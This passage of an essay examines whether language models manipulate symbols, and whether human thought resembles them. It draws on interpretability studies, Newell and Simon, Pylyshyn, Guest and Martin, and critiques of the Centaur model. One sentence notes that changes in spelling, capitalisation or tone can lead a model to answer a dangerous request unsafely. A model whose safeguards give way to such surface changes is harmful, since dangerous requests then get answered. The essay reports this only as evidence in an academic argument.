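They gave the model two complete groups of three words and one incomplete group, such as "lamp river lamp", "seven cloud seven" and "blue chair". The pattern is ABA, so the missing word is "blue". If the first two groups had followed the pattern ABB, it would be "chair". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between particular words were no help. The model was right 95% of the time, and Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head behind this:

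1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the last word of a complete group with the words before it. The second "lamp" matches the first word of its group. The heads pass on the position of the match and very little about lamps, so their output for "lamp" is much the same as for "seven". Both amount to "A".
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use the earlier groups to predict that an A comes next.
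3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that plays the part of A in the incomplete group and copy it.

Programmers call the last step dereferencing, which means following a pointer to the content it points to, as when a program follows *go to 20* and finds "P or Q".

To check that the heads do this, Yang and colleagues took a word that was an A in one prompt and a B in another, and transplanted the heads' output from one prompt to the other. The model's prediction shifted towards the answer that fitted the other pattern. They also switched off heads, starting with the most important, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the unimportant heads in the same layers to get the same result.

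This operation is sensitive to structure in almost exactly the classical sense. The same heads apply to any words that form the pattern, as one rule for "P and Q" applies to any P and Q. But the abstraction is imperfect, because the output of the abstraction and induction heads still contains traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same. The task is also very simple, and the researchers analysed only prompts that the model got right.

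### Right answers without symbols

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on nearly the same task. They wanted to know when a network develops something like the variables A and B. Their test was to edit the vector for the last word of the complete group, removing the average code for A and adding the average code for B, or the reverse. They then counted how often the network switched to the answer that fitted the other pattern. The rate depended on how varied the training data were:

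| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The second row is the most important. Those networks gave the right answers, even on new examples, but the edit almost never affected them. Li and Webb think they were relying on statistics about individual words. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when the researchers reversed the roles that words had always had in training. So a high score doesn't show that a network is using symbols, and a network that doesn't use them may fail when the statistics change. With much more training, the small-vocabulary networks did develop variables, long after they had learned the task.

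Even the networks with variables worked somewhat differently from Llama3-70B. They had symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using the other two kinds of head, they rotated the vectors by an amount that depended on the pattern. This moved the right word to where the output layer could read it.

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might seem to favour symbols, such as using the same weights at every position. The variables still appeared, even in plain feed-forward networks with no attention. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that an ordinary network could acquire something like variables, and this result counts against them. But it also supports their case, because nothing in the network's architecture makes it acquire variables, and they had argued that an explanation of systematicity should come from the architecture.

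Full-sized models can fail too. Griffiths and colleagues note that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. A misspelling would not affect an operation that depended only on the structure of the request.

### Memory without rewiring

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that connectionist systems "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", because adding units rewires the network.

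Transformers show that this is wrong. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are the same at every position, so a longer text needs more vectors but no new weights. For a text of 10 tokens, an attention head calculates 55 scores, one for each token paired with itself and with every earlier token. For 1,000 tokens, it calculates 500,500 with the same weights. The new vectors connect to the old ones, but by a rule fixed in advance, like a Turing machine's table.

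Earlier recurrent networks also used the same weights for every word, but they had to compress the whole text into a vector of fixed size. A transformer's stored state grows with the text. Before transformers, *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) introduced a network that uses attention to read from and write to a separate memory. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025), a review, describes later designs, including one that looks things up in a store that can grow to 262,000 tokens.

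In practice, every model can process only a limited length of text, and many networks do worse on texts longer than those in their training. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of these failures may reflect limits on memory, like people's trouble with deeply nested sentences. But more memory won't help a model that fails because it has learned a method that works only for short texts.

### Text as a tape

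Language models can also use the text they write as memory. A model asked for 347 × 26 with no working has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. If it can first write that 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, it can look back at these results and add them to get 9,022. Each new token also gives it another full pass.

For a standard language model, the text works like the note that Turing's clerk leaves himself when he stops work. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the tokens so far, so someone could erase the model's activations, give the text to another copy and get the same probabilities.

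The weights correspond to the machine table and the text to the tape, but a language model can't erase anything, and it can look at the whole text at once instead of one square. The table is also enormous, and it holds nearly all of the model's knowledge. Newell and Simon remarked in 1976 that designers had always treated the table as a small controller, and that nobody had thought of it as holding most of a system's knowledge.

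Whether this tape makes the model a symbol system depends on whether the tape counts as part of the system. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory is about mental representations. When a person does long multiplication on paper, we can't infer the format of their thoughts from the symbols they write, and the same is true of a model that writes out its working. Newell and Simon, however, described a Turing machine as having two memories, the tape and the finite control, so it is natural to compare their definition with the model and its text together.

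### Newell and Simon's requirements

Newell and Simon required that expressions can designate objects and that the system can carry out processes that expressions designate. GPT-OSS can do both, at least on a small scale. In the task with Python code, the prompt defines two functions and two lists, and then applies one function to one list. When McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors that encode which list the program uses, GPT-OSS gave the answer for the other list 96% of the time. Their other five requirements are harder to meet:

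| Requirement | A language model that can reread its own text |
|---|---|
| A symbol can designate any expression | Largely met. A prompt can define *x* as any list, but familiar words probably keep some of their old associations. |
| Some expression designates every process the machine is capable of | Doubtful. "Reverse this list" starts one process, but no phrase need correspond to what a particular attention head does. |
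| The machine can create any expression and modify it in any way | Partly met. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the model can produce any text, but it can't alter earlier text. It can only write a corrected copy. |
| Expressions last until something changes or deletes them | Met for text, up to the model's maximum length. The vectors change at every layer. |
| The number of expressions is essentially unbounded | Not met by the model alone. |

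A model that can save and edit files meets the last three about as well as an ordinary computer does. This shows rather little about the model itself, because the files belong to a conventional computer, which was already a symbol system. The doubtful row is the most serious. A programmer can write an instruction for anything a LISP machine can do, but a language model's users find out by experiment what a given phrase will make it do.

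### Three readings of the evidence

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models purely connectionist, in contrast to SOAR, a program that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. It also reports that symbolic representations have emerged inside language models. Both statements can be true if the first describes how the models are built and the second describes what they have come to do. Researchers disagree about how close this comes to manipulating symbols.

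Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a successful network to implement a classical system. Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating the old claim that human cognitive abilities need symbol processing of some kind, although they think networks can learn it. The three kinds of head are the best evidence for this reading, but the traces of particular words are evidence against it, because a classical variable does not retain its previous value.

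McCoy and colleagues think that language models approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, a view that Smolensky called *limitivism* in 1988. Their most surprising evidence comes from reconstructing complicated sentences from the middle layer of GPT-OSS. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with the equation's, although it had trained only on the model's. They infer that the equation is a tidier version of a structure that the model realises imperfectly. The edits worked only 90% of the time, which could instead mean that the researchers chose slightly wrong roles and the model's own symbols are exact. But an equation with the wrong roles should have made the decoder less accurate.

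The remaining possibility is that language models succeed without symbols, and that symbols are only a convenient description. Griffiths and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that networks now show enough compositionality and productivity to undermine the old argument that these abilities are evidence of symbols in the mind. On their view, symbols describe the problems a mind has to solve (Marr's computational level), while networks explain how it solves them. Even they expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks implementing symbols exactly and using no symbols at all.

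The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Taylor Webb co-wrote both studies of ABA patterns, and he and McCoy also co-wrote the article by Griffiths and colleagues. Still, approximation fits the results best on symbolic tasks. There is much less evidence about open-ended conversation or writing.

### The 1976 hypothesis after language models

*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) stresses that Newell and Simon offered their hypothesis as an empirical generalisation. What language models do can therefore be evidence for or against it.

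By December 2026, language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Newell and Simon's standard was the scope of human action. A defender of the hypothesis can still say that models fall short of this, for instance in dealing with the physical world. But that defence is much weaker than it was when networks could only form past tenses, because theorem proving was the first sign of machine intelligence that Newell and Simon offered.

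If language models do meet the standard, one possibility is that they are physical symbol systems. The hypothesis then survives, and language models are the best evidence yet that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. But its defenders have to choose what makes the models symbol systems. If it is the text and files around the model, the hypothesis is true but explains little, since the text and files would be useless without the weights. If it is the structure that McCoy and Yang found inside the model, the hypothesis is a substantial claim, but "symbol" has to include patterns that are only approximately abstract and that nobody designed.

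The other possibility is that language models are not physical symbol systems, because they fail the requirement about processes or because their internal variables are too impure to count as symbols. In that case the claim that symbol systems are necessary is false. The claim that they are sufficient could still be true, but Newell and Simon could no longer support it by pointing to the absence of rivals. A language model is a more serious rival than the psychological schools they dismissed as vague, because it is specified exactly, including every weight.

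Settling which possibility is right would require analysing how the models work, and so far researchers have done this only for simple tasks in modest models. Turning a sentence into the passive, as GPT-OSS does, is much simpler than producing a new proof. A proof consists of symbols, and a checker can verify it line by line, but the model's search for it took place largely in vectors.

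## Why "the mind computes" does not imply "the mind is like a language model"

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is probably the best-known person to have said that human minds work like language models. The abstract for his June 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, hosted by the University of Bristol, describes these models as "by far the best model we have of how people understand language". He has also called it "very clear" that people understand language "in much the same way" as the models do, according to the magazine R&D World.

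Hinton traces the idea to a tiny 1985 network that he introduced as a theory of how people learn what words mean. The network turned each word into a pattern of active features, and learned those features by predicting the next word. It stored no sentences, but could complete some that were not in its training data. Hinton regards today's language models as its descendants.

Hinton is more cautious about learning. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked him how similar the brain's way of learning is to a language model's. Hinton called this a huge open question, and answered, "At a very abstract level, I believe it's quite similar." He thinks that both find out, for each connection, whether strengthening or weakening it would improve the whole system's performance. But nobody knows how the brain does this, and the brain has a different problem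 to solve because it has far less experience per connection. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. On Hinton's figures, a person has about a hundred trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds, or 50,000 connections for every second of experience.

Mounk acknowledged important differences between people and AI but described human minds as "more analogous to being neural networks themselves" than to systems that apply rules of logic. Researchers also make narrower claims of this kind, as in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025).

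### The tempting inference

All of these are versions of the resemblance claim. Hinton does not derive his version from computationalism, but it is easy to think that one could:

1. Minds compute.
2. Language models compute.
3. So minds are like language models.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. By the same reasoning, minds would be like the digit-flipping machine, because minds compute and so does the machine. Those premises are just as good, but nobody would accept the conclusion. In each case, it follows only that both systems compute.

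The argument is more tempting with language models than with the digit-flipper because language models talk. Its appeal comes from an unstated premise, that computing systems which produce similar results must compute in similar ways. If that premise were true, the argument would be much stronger, but it would no longer need computationalism, because the similar results would support the conclusion on their own.

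### What follows from what

The three claims are related as follows:

| If this is true | Does computationalism follow? | Does classical computationalism follow? | Does the resemblance claim follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computationalism** | – | No. A mind could compute without structured symbols, as many neural networks do. | No. There are endless ways of computing, and a language model uses only some of them. |
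| **Classical computationalism** | Yes. Operating on structured symbols is one way of computing. | – | No. It counts against resemblance, unless language models work on structured symbols too. |
| **The resemblance claim** | Yes, if the likeness extends to operations, because a language model's operations are computations. | Only if language models work on structured symbols, which researchers dispute. | – |

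Some computationalists accept neither of the narrower claims. The Brains Blog's *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, for example, defends the view that mechanisms in the brain manipulate variables according to rules, and that the same variables could exist in other materials. On this view, cognition is a kind of computation, but it doesn't require a language of thought or anything like a transformer.

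The table also shows that the mind could be a computing system even if people don't think like ChatGPT. Computationalism doesn't imply that they do, so a difference between the two would not be evidence against computationalism.

The classical claim is the one that conflicts with the idea that the mind resembles a language model. If human thinking consists of structure-sensitive operations on structured symbols, as Fodor held, and a language model has no such operations, then the two work differently. Hinton accepts this conflict. He told Mounk that language models have "no special internal symbolic language", and that their only symbols are the words at the input and output.

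There is some evidence from simple tasks that a language model's network implements a symbol system. If it does, the conflict goes away, but that would show only that people and language models have the same general kind of machinery. Two symbol systems can run different programs, even for the same task. For example, the chess program MATER and human players searched for moves differently. Classical computationalists can describe both methods as symbol manipulation, so we can't tell from their theory alone which one people use.

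### Two ways to add

Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author in 1988, distinguished two degrees of similarity between a program and a mind. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also reach that output by the same process.

Adding two four-digit numbers shows the difference. There are 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999, so there are 100 million pairs to add. One machine could store the answer for every pair in a table and look up the one it needs.

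Another machine could use the column method taught in school. Block and Rey (1998) point out in *Mind, computational theories of* that rules that apply to decimal numerals can capture addition. The machine needs a digit fact, giving what to write and what to carry, for each pair of digits with or without a 1 carried from the previous column. That makes 10 × 10 × 2, or 200, digit facts.

To work out 4,768 + 3,557, it starts on the right:

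1. 8 + 7 = 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1.
2. 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1.
3. 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1.
4. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so it writes 8.

The answer is 8,325, and the table of answers gives the same one. If both machines are working properly, nobody can tell them apart by checking their answers to four-digit sums. They are weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent, and the difference shows up elsewhere:

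| | Table of answers | Column method |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | 100 million answers | 200 digit facts and a procedure |
| Time | The same for every sum, if all entries are equally easy to find | Longer for numbers with more digits, and perhaps for sums with more carrying |
| Effect of one wrong entry | One wrong answer | At least a million wrong answers, if the entry is for 8 + 7 with nothing carried |
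| Typical mistake | Any wrong number | Forgetting to carry, which turns 8,325 into 7,215 |
| Five-digit numbers | Needs 10 billion answers | Needs no new facts, only another column |

The million wrong answers come from the sums in which the first number ends in 8 and the second in 7. There are 1,000 numbers of each kind, which makes a million pairs.

Nobody thinks that people add four-digit numbers from a memorized table, since learning one answer a second without sleeping would take more than three years. But a table can be a useful extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1981 argument by Ned Block about a machine that could pass for a person in conversation without coming close to real thought. The machine looks up a stored reply to whatever the other person has said so far. Language models don't work this way, since they have far too few weights to store a reply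 to every conversation. But many processes between the pure table and the column method also give the right answers, and a network might learn any of them.

### How to find out which process a system uses

Psychologists look for evidence like the differences between the two machines when they study people. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, describes several kinds, including which problems people find harder, which errors they make, and which intermediate states they pass through. If someone takes longer over sums with carrying, gets answers that are off by exactly 10 or 100, and mutters "carry the one", it's reasonable to conclude that they are adding in columns.

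For strong equivalence, Pylyshyn also required the basic operations to match. Suppose two people use the column method, but one remembers that 8 + 7 is 15 and the other counts up from 8 on her fingers. They go through the same columns in the same order, but large digits take the second person longer because her basic operations are different. Pylyshyn called a system's basic operations its *functional architecture*, and compared a description of them to the manual for a programming language. He proposed a test to separate the architecture from what people do with it. If people's beliefs or goals can change how a process works, it isn't part of the architecture. The illusion with the arrowheads passes this test, since knowing that the lines are equal doesn't change how they look.

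*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence such as timing and verbal reports can't decide between rival computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a particular type of brain state. For example, if the brain carried a 1 by a different physical process each time, there would be no reason to expect carrying to take the same time. The paper concludes that researchers have to study the brain's computations and its physical processes together. This is a problem for computationalists who hoped to study the mind without studying the brain, but it doesn't affect the point that two systems can agree on every answer and still work differently.

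Pylyshyn's two standards also show that the resemblance claim is incomplete until someone specifies how close the match has to be. If only the answers have to match, the table of 100 million sums resembles a person doing arithmetic. If every basic operation has to match, a person and a language model almost certainly don't resemble each other, because softmax isn't a basic operation of the brain as far as anyone knows. A useful resemblance claim has to be about something in between, such as how both represent who did what to whom in a sentence.

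### Guest and Martin on inferring a process from performance

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out in logical form the way they think researchers argue from a network's performance to the human mind:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then the model does what humans do.
- This model correlates with the data.
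- So this model does what humans do.

The argument has a valid form: if it's raining, the match is off; it's raining; so the match is off. Guest and Martin object to the premise that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do. Anyone who accepts this premise also has to accept that a model which doesn't do what humans do won't correlate with the data. But some networks classify ordinary photographs much as people do, then label a panda as a gibbon after changes to the picture that no person would notice. These networks clearly don't see as people do. Researchers who find such a failure usually conclude that the network needs some improvement, not that the earlier match with people was an illusion. So they apply the premise to a model's successes but not to its failures.

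According to Guest and Martin, it is reasonable to believe that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But concluding from a good correlation that the model does what humans do is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. Similarly, rain may cancel a match, but a cancelled match doesn't prove that it's raining, because the visiting team may have missed its train.

Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and tell the same time, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Opening the digital clock would not show how the gears in the other work. Someone who inferred the mechanism from the shared behaviour might conclude that digital clocks need winding. We can open both clocks to check, but nobody yet knows the brain's mechanisms well enough to check a model against them.

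Similar results don't guarantee similar processes, because different mechanisms can do the same job, which is the point of multiple realizability. The inference from "the mind computes" to "the mind is like a language model" therefore depends on an unstated and unreliable premise, that systems with similar results work in similar ways.

### Why good prediction is still some evidence

A successful prediction can support a theory without logically proving it, and Guest and Martin don't show otherwise. Physicists also rely on this when they predict a result from a theory, observe it and become more confident in the theory. If such results were no evidence, most of science would be unsupported. Similarly, when rain can cancel a match, a cancelled match is some evidence of rain, and how much depends on how often matches are cancelled for other reasons.

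The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose someone is initially 20% confident that a model uses the human process for some task, and a model that uses this process has a 90% chance of matching the human data. If a model with a different process would match only 30% of the time, a match should raise their confidence to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If it would match 85% of the time, a match should raise their confidence only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.68), or 21%.

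The second case is often closer to the truth for language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to produce similar text, whatever process they use. We therefore learn little about how people write letters of complaint from a model that writes a plausible one. We learn more when a model makes the same strange mistake as people on a kind of problem that never appears in its training data.

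Guest and Martin don't deny that such evidence exists. In a footnote, they write that they do not recommend using the rules of deduction for problems of induction, and they note that inference to the best explanation has the same form as affirming the consequent. They object that this kind of inference works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that neuroscience has reached that point. The answer is probably to compare more models.

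Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, propose rules for doing so. They regard a good match as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, and think that a match in a single model is at most a "proof of possibility". It becomes stronger evidence when researchers:

- test the conditions on which rival theories disagree, and not only average performance;
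- compare the model with other models, including simple statistical ones;
- remove or alter parts of the model, or change its training, and check whether the match disappears as the theory predicts.

For addition, a test on random four-digit sums would be useless, because a person with a pencil and both machines would get nearly all of them right. A test that compared performance on sums with and without carrying might show which machine adds more like the person.

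Shah and colleagues also stress that researchers have to decide what in a model corresponds to a human measurement. A language model's response time depends largely on the chips it runs on, so researchers often substitute how low a probability the model assigned to each word, or how long its written reasoning was. Each choice is a theoretical assumption, and a model may fit human data well under one and badly under another. A claim that a model matches people therefore depends on both the model and the assumption.

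### Does a language model's success refute the classical theory?

Hinton also argues in the opposite direction, from language models to people. R&D World quotes him as saying that advocates of symbolic AI hold that people understand language by using symbolic rules, "but they could never make it work". He made a similar argument to Mounk against the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that people are born with knowledge of grammar. Language models start with no such knowledge and end up with excellent grammar, so Hinton concluded that "you don't need any innate knowledge of language", only a lot of language and a fairly universal way of learning.

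Even if a system can produce fluent language without symbolic rules, people might still use them, just as older clocks still had gears after the digital clock was invented. Concluding from such a system that people don't use symbolic rules has the same gap as concluding that the mind is like a language model because it computes.

Hinton's own figures raise a further problem for the argument about grammar. Language models learn grammar from trillions of examples, but a child has only a few years of experience. A learner without innate knowledge can learn grammar from the larger amount but may be unable to learn it from the smaller.

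Still, the success of language models has made some arguments *for* the classical theory much weaker, such as Fodor's "only game in town" argument and Newell and Simon's appeal to the lack of rivals. Hand-written symbolic programs also failed to produce fluent conversation, which is weak evidence against the theory. One might expect programs built on the right principles to get further, but people could fail to write down a mind's rules for many reasons, such as there being too many of them.

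The argument from systematicity is less affected. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all human minds are systematic, and a language model that has become systematic through training explains this only if people become systematic in the same way. Using language models to dismiss the classical theory on this point would therefore assume that minds resemble language models in this respect, which is what has to be shown.

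It also matters whether language models work without symbols. Hinton told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that a model's vector for "cat" is "very different from a symbol system", because it captures how similar cats are to other things, whereas all anyone can tell about two symbols is whether they are the same. That is true of the symbols on a Turing machine's tape, but classical theorists are mainly concerned with how representations combine, and a word's vector can capture such similarities and still be part of a larger structure. If language models have learned something close to symbol manipulation, as some of the evidence suggests, their success may even support the classical theory.

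### Computationalism about consciousness

People also use "computationalism" for the claim that carrying out the right kind of computation is enough to be conscious, whether in brain cells or computer chips. Philosophers more precisely call this claim *computational functionalism*.

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two ideas that help separate computational functionalism about consciousness from theories about thinking. As Frances Egan describes them, *computational sufficiency* is the idea that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind, and *computational explanation* is the idea that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. Computational functionalism about consciousness is a version of the first idea, and classical computationalism is a version of the second. Classical computationalism explains how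 some beliefs lead to others, but does not address whether thinking feels like anything.

Someone can therefore consistently accept the classical theory and reject computational functionalism. They could hold that reasoning is symbol manipulation but that being in pain also requires some biological property of the brain. Someone can also consistently accept computational functionalism and reject the classical theory, since the computation that produces consciousness might not involve structured symbols.

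Computational functionalism also does not imply that every computing system is conscious. It is the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so someone who accepts it can still deny that a pocket calculator or the digit-flipper feels anything. To conclude that a language model is conscious, one would need a theory of which computations matter and evidence that the model carries them out.

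According to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026), Hinton argued in a May 2026 lecture that people misunderstand "subjective experience" and its connection with AI. This is independent of his claim that people and language models understand language in much the same way.

A computational functionalist would have to count a language model as conscious if it carried out exactly the same computations as a conscious person. A partial resemblance, such as a similar way of representing the meanings of words, would not be enough unless the shared part were the part of human thinking that produces consciousness.

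## 2022 to 2026: evidence on how far human thought resembles a language model

Nobody can tell from computationalism alone whether people think as language models do, so researchers have to compare how the two behave, learn, and represent information. A match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in another. For example, a model could make the same mistakes as people but need ten thousand times as much text to learn. Most of the studies used models that were no longer among the strongest by December 2026, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer models might match people better or worse.

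### Working out what "wudsy" means

Logic is the kind of thinking that the classical theory fits most naturally. In 2016 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues reported an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of made-up adjectives such as "wudsy". Participants saw sets of up to five objects, which varied in size, colour and shape, and picked out the ones they thought were wudsy. They then found out which ones were, and went on to the next set. Of the 112 rules tested, 34 depended only on the object's own features, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "same shape as a yellow object".

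Suppose the rule is "circle or blue", and the first set contains a blue triangle and a green circle, which are wudsy, and a green triangle, which isn't. Someone might guess that everything except green triangles is wudsy. They will then get a yellow triangle in the next set wrong and have to revise the guess. Mistakes like this show which rules people are considering, so a good model of human learning should make similar mistakes at the same points.

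The models that did this best were Bayesian versions of the language of thought. These models have built-in logical operators like AND and NOT, which language models lack, and combine them into candidate rules. As examples arrive, they raise the probability of the rules that fit and lower that of the rest.

Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman gave the task to ten language models in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describing each object in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". These are the scores on the last quarter of the objects, by which time the learner had seen plenty of examples:

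| Learner | Rules like "circle or blue" | Rules that involve other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Bayesian model | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

In their second experiment, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. On the simpler rules, its answers agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, so the stated rules were probably not just made up afterwards. But they were long-winded. For "circle or blue", GPT-4 gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is equivalent. It ended up with a correct rule for 44% of the simpler rules, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. For rules that involved other objects, it never found the correct rule and instead strung together features of past examples. We can't tell which style is more human, because the participants in 2016 described their rules much less precisely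 than they seemed to apply them.

In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues compared the proportion of people who called each object wudsy with the probability Gemma gave to that answer over the course of learning. They first adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights to fit human answers on one set of object lists, then tested it on different lists. The adjusted model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best Bayesian model, and its accuracy often rose and dipped at the same points as people's. When the researchers instead adjusted it to give *correct* answers, it got 92.7% right but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so becoming good at the task was not enough to make it err as people do.

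In the fourth experiment, Loo and colleagues left 20 of the 112 rules out of the adjustment. The model fit those 20 about as well as the rest, which suggests it had not just learned a separate trick for each rule. But the good fit did not extend to rules with a new logical ingredient, such as "has the majority colour". Even after adjustment on the matching "minority" rule, the model accounted for only 22% of the variation on the "majority" one.

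This is good evidence that a network with no built-in logic can go through much the same series of guesses as people. It is weaker evidence about unadjusted language models. An earlier study by Kevin Ellis found that GPT-4 without any adjustment accounted for only about 42% of the variation. Adjusting 2% of Gemma's weights also means changing well over 100 million numbers. Piantadosi and colleagues fitted their Bayesian model to human answers too, but it has far fewer numbers to adjust. People also learned some rules, such as "same colour as another object", that the adjusted model never did.

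Loo and colleagues think the language model is unlikely to be just an implementation of the Bayesian one, since it fits people better and produces different rules. It might use different logical operators, revise its guesses differently, or both, but their experiments don't show which.

### Centaur

While the wudsy experiment is a single task, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including gambling games, memory tests and planning problems. Each transcript gives the instructions, then records what the participant saw and chose on each trial. The collection, called Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices.

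They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They added 0.15% more weights and left the original ones unchanged. They called the resulting model Centaur.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the probability it had given to the choice the person made. Centaur's average score corresponds to a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

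Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training data. One was a game about magic carpets, which had appeared in its training data as a story about spaceships looking for treasure. Another was a gambling game with three options, when its training had included gambling games with two options or more than three, but not three. In this game, the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made was 66% for Centaur and 38% for the specialised model, whose result was barely better than the 33% expected from guessing.

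Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could behave like a person throughout a game, which is harder than predicting the next choice, by feeding its own choices back to it. In a two-option gambling game it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In games where the task was to guess what another player would do, it was good at predicting human players (64%) and bad at predicting an artificial one (35%), as were the people in the original study.

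### Predicting people without the instructions

Critics have questioned whether Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's next choices well, but plays systematically differently from them when it makes its own choices. The tests included a game in which the better of two options changes partway through.

A model can predict a person's choices well without behaving like a person when it plays by itself. If a player chooses the left option 20 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 20 times, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" will correctly predict 38 of the last 39 choices. But if the program played by itself, it would never switch. Centaur's failure to simulate people here and its successful simulations in the original paper come from different games, so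 both results can be true, but together they show that Centaur doesn't behave like a person in every game.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. It might have worked out the task from what was left, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further. They chose the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways:

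| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| The record of the trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The same record, with a false instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. They added that Centaur performed significantly better with its normal input, so it uses some of the context, and that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

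The false instruction is the least convincing of these tests. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants did, not to follow instructions itself. If the record shows a participant pressing other keys, a good predictor should ignore a line at the top telling participants to press J every time. With the instructions removed, the record still describes the choices and the points they earned, so an intelligent reader could often infer the game. But nobody could infer the task from the bare sequence of choices, so beating a specialised model with only that sequence can't be a sign of understanding the task. It may mean only that people's choices follow sequential patterns that the specialised models leave out.

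Other critics changed the experiments. According to the University of Bristol, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. This is a serious problem for a model of the mind, because people's limits are some of the best evidence about how they think, as Simon and Newell found with chess players. *Centaur: A model without a theory* also reports "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple changes to the experiments, and adds that Centaur never faced a severe test of psychological theory.

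The more basic objection is that Centaur would explain little even if it predicted behaviour perfectly. Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that "prediction in this context is a red herring". Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He notes that the team's 2024 draft presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version made a weaker claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should compare mechanisms as well as outputs.

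Marcel Binz, who led the work, agreed that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hopes that it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. In BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, he said that there are no guarantees in completely new experiments, so people have to check case by case. He also said that the team planned to add processes known from human psychology, such as particular kinds of memory and forgetting. The team doesn't seem to have answered the experimental criticisms in detail. For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked about a newer study that disputed the results but received no reply before publication.

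Centaur is reasonable to use as a benchmark, because if it predicts a set of choices much better than the best theory does, the theory is missing something. But a model that needs this much checking is poor evidence that people work as it does. Centaur is also a version of the language model Llama that its makers trained further to resemble people. Without that training, Llama did slightly worse overall than the specialised models.

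### How many words it takes

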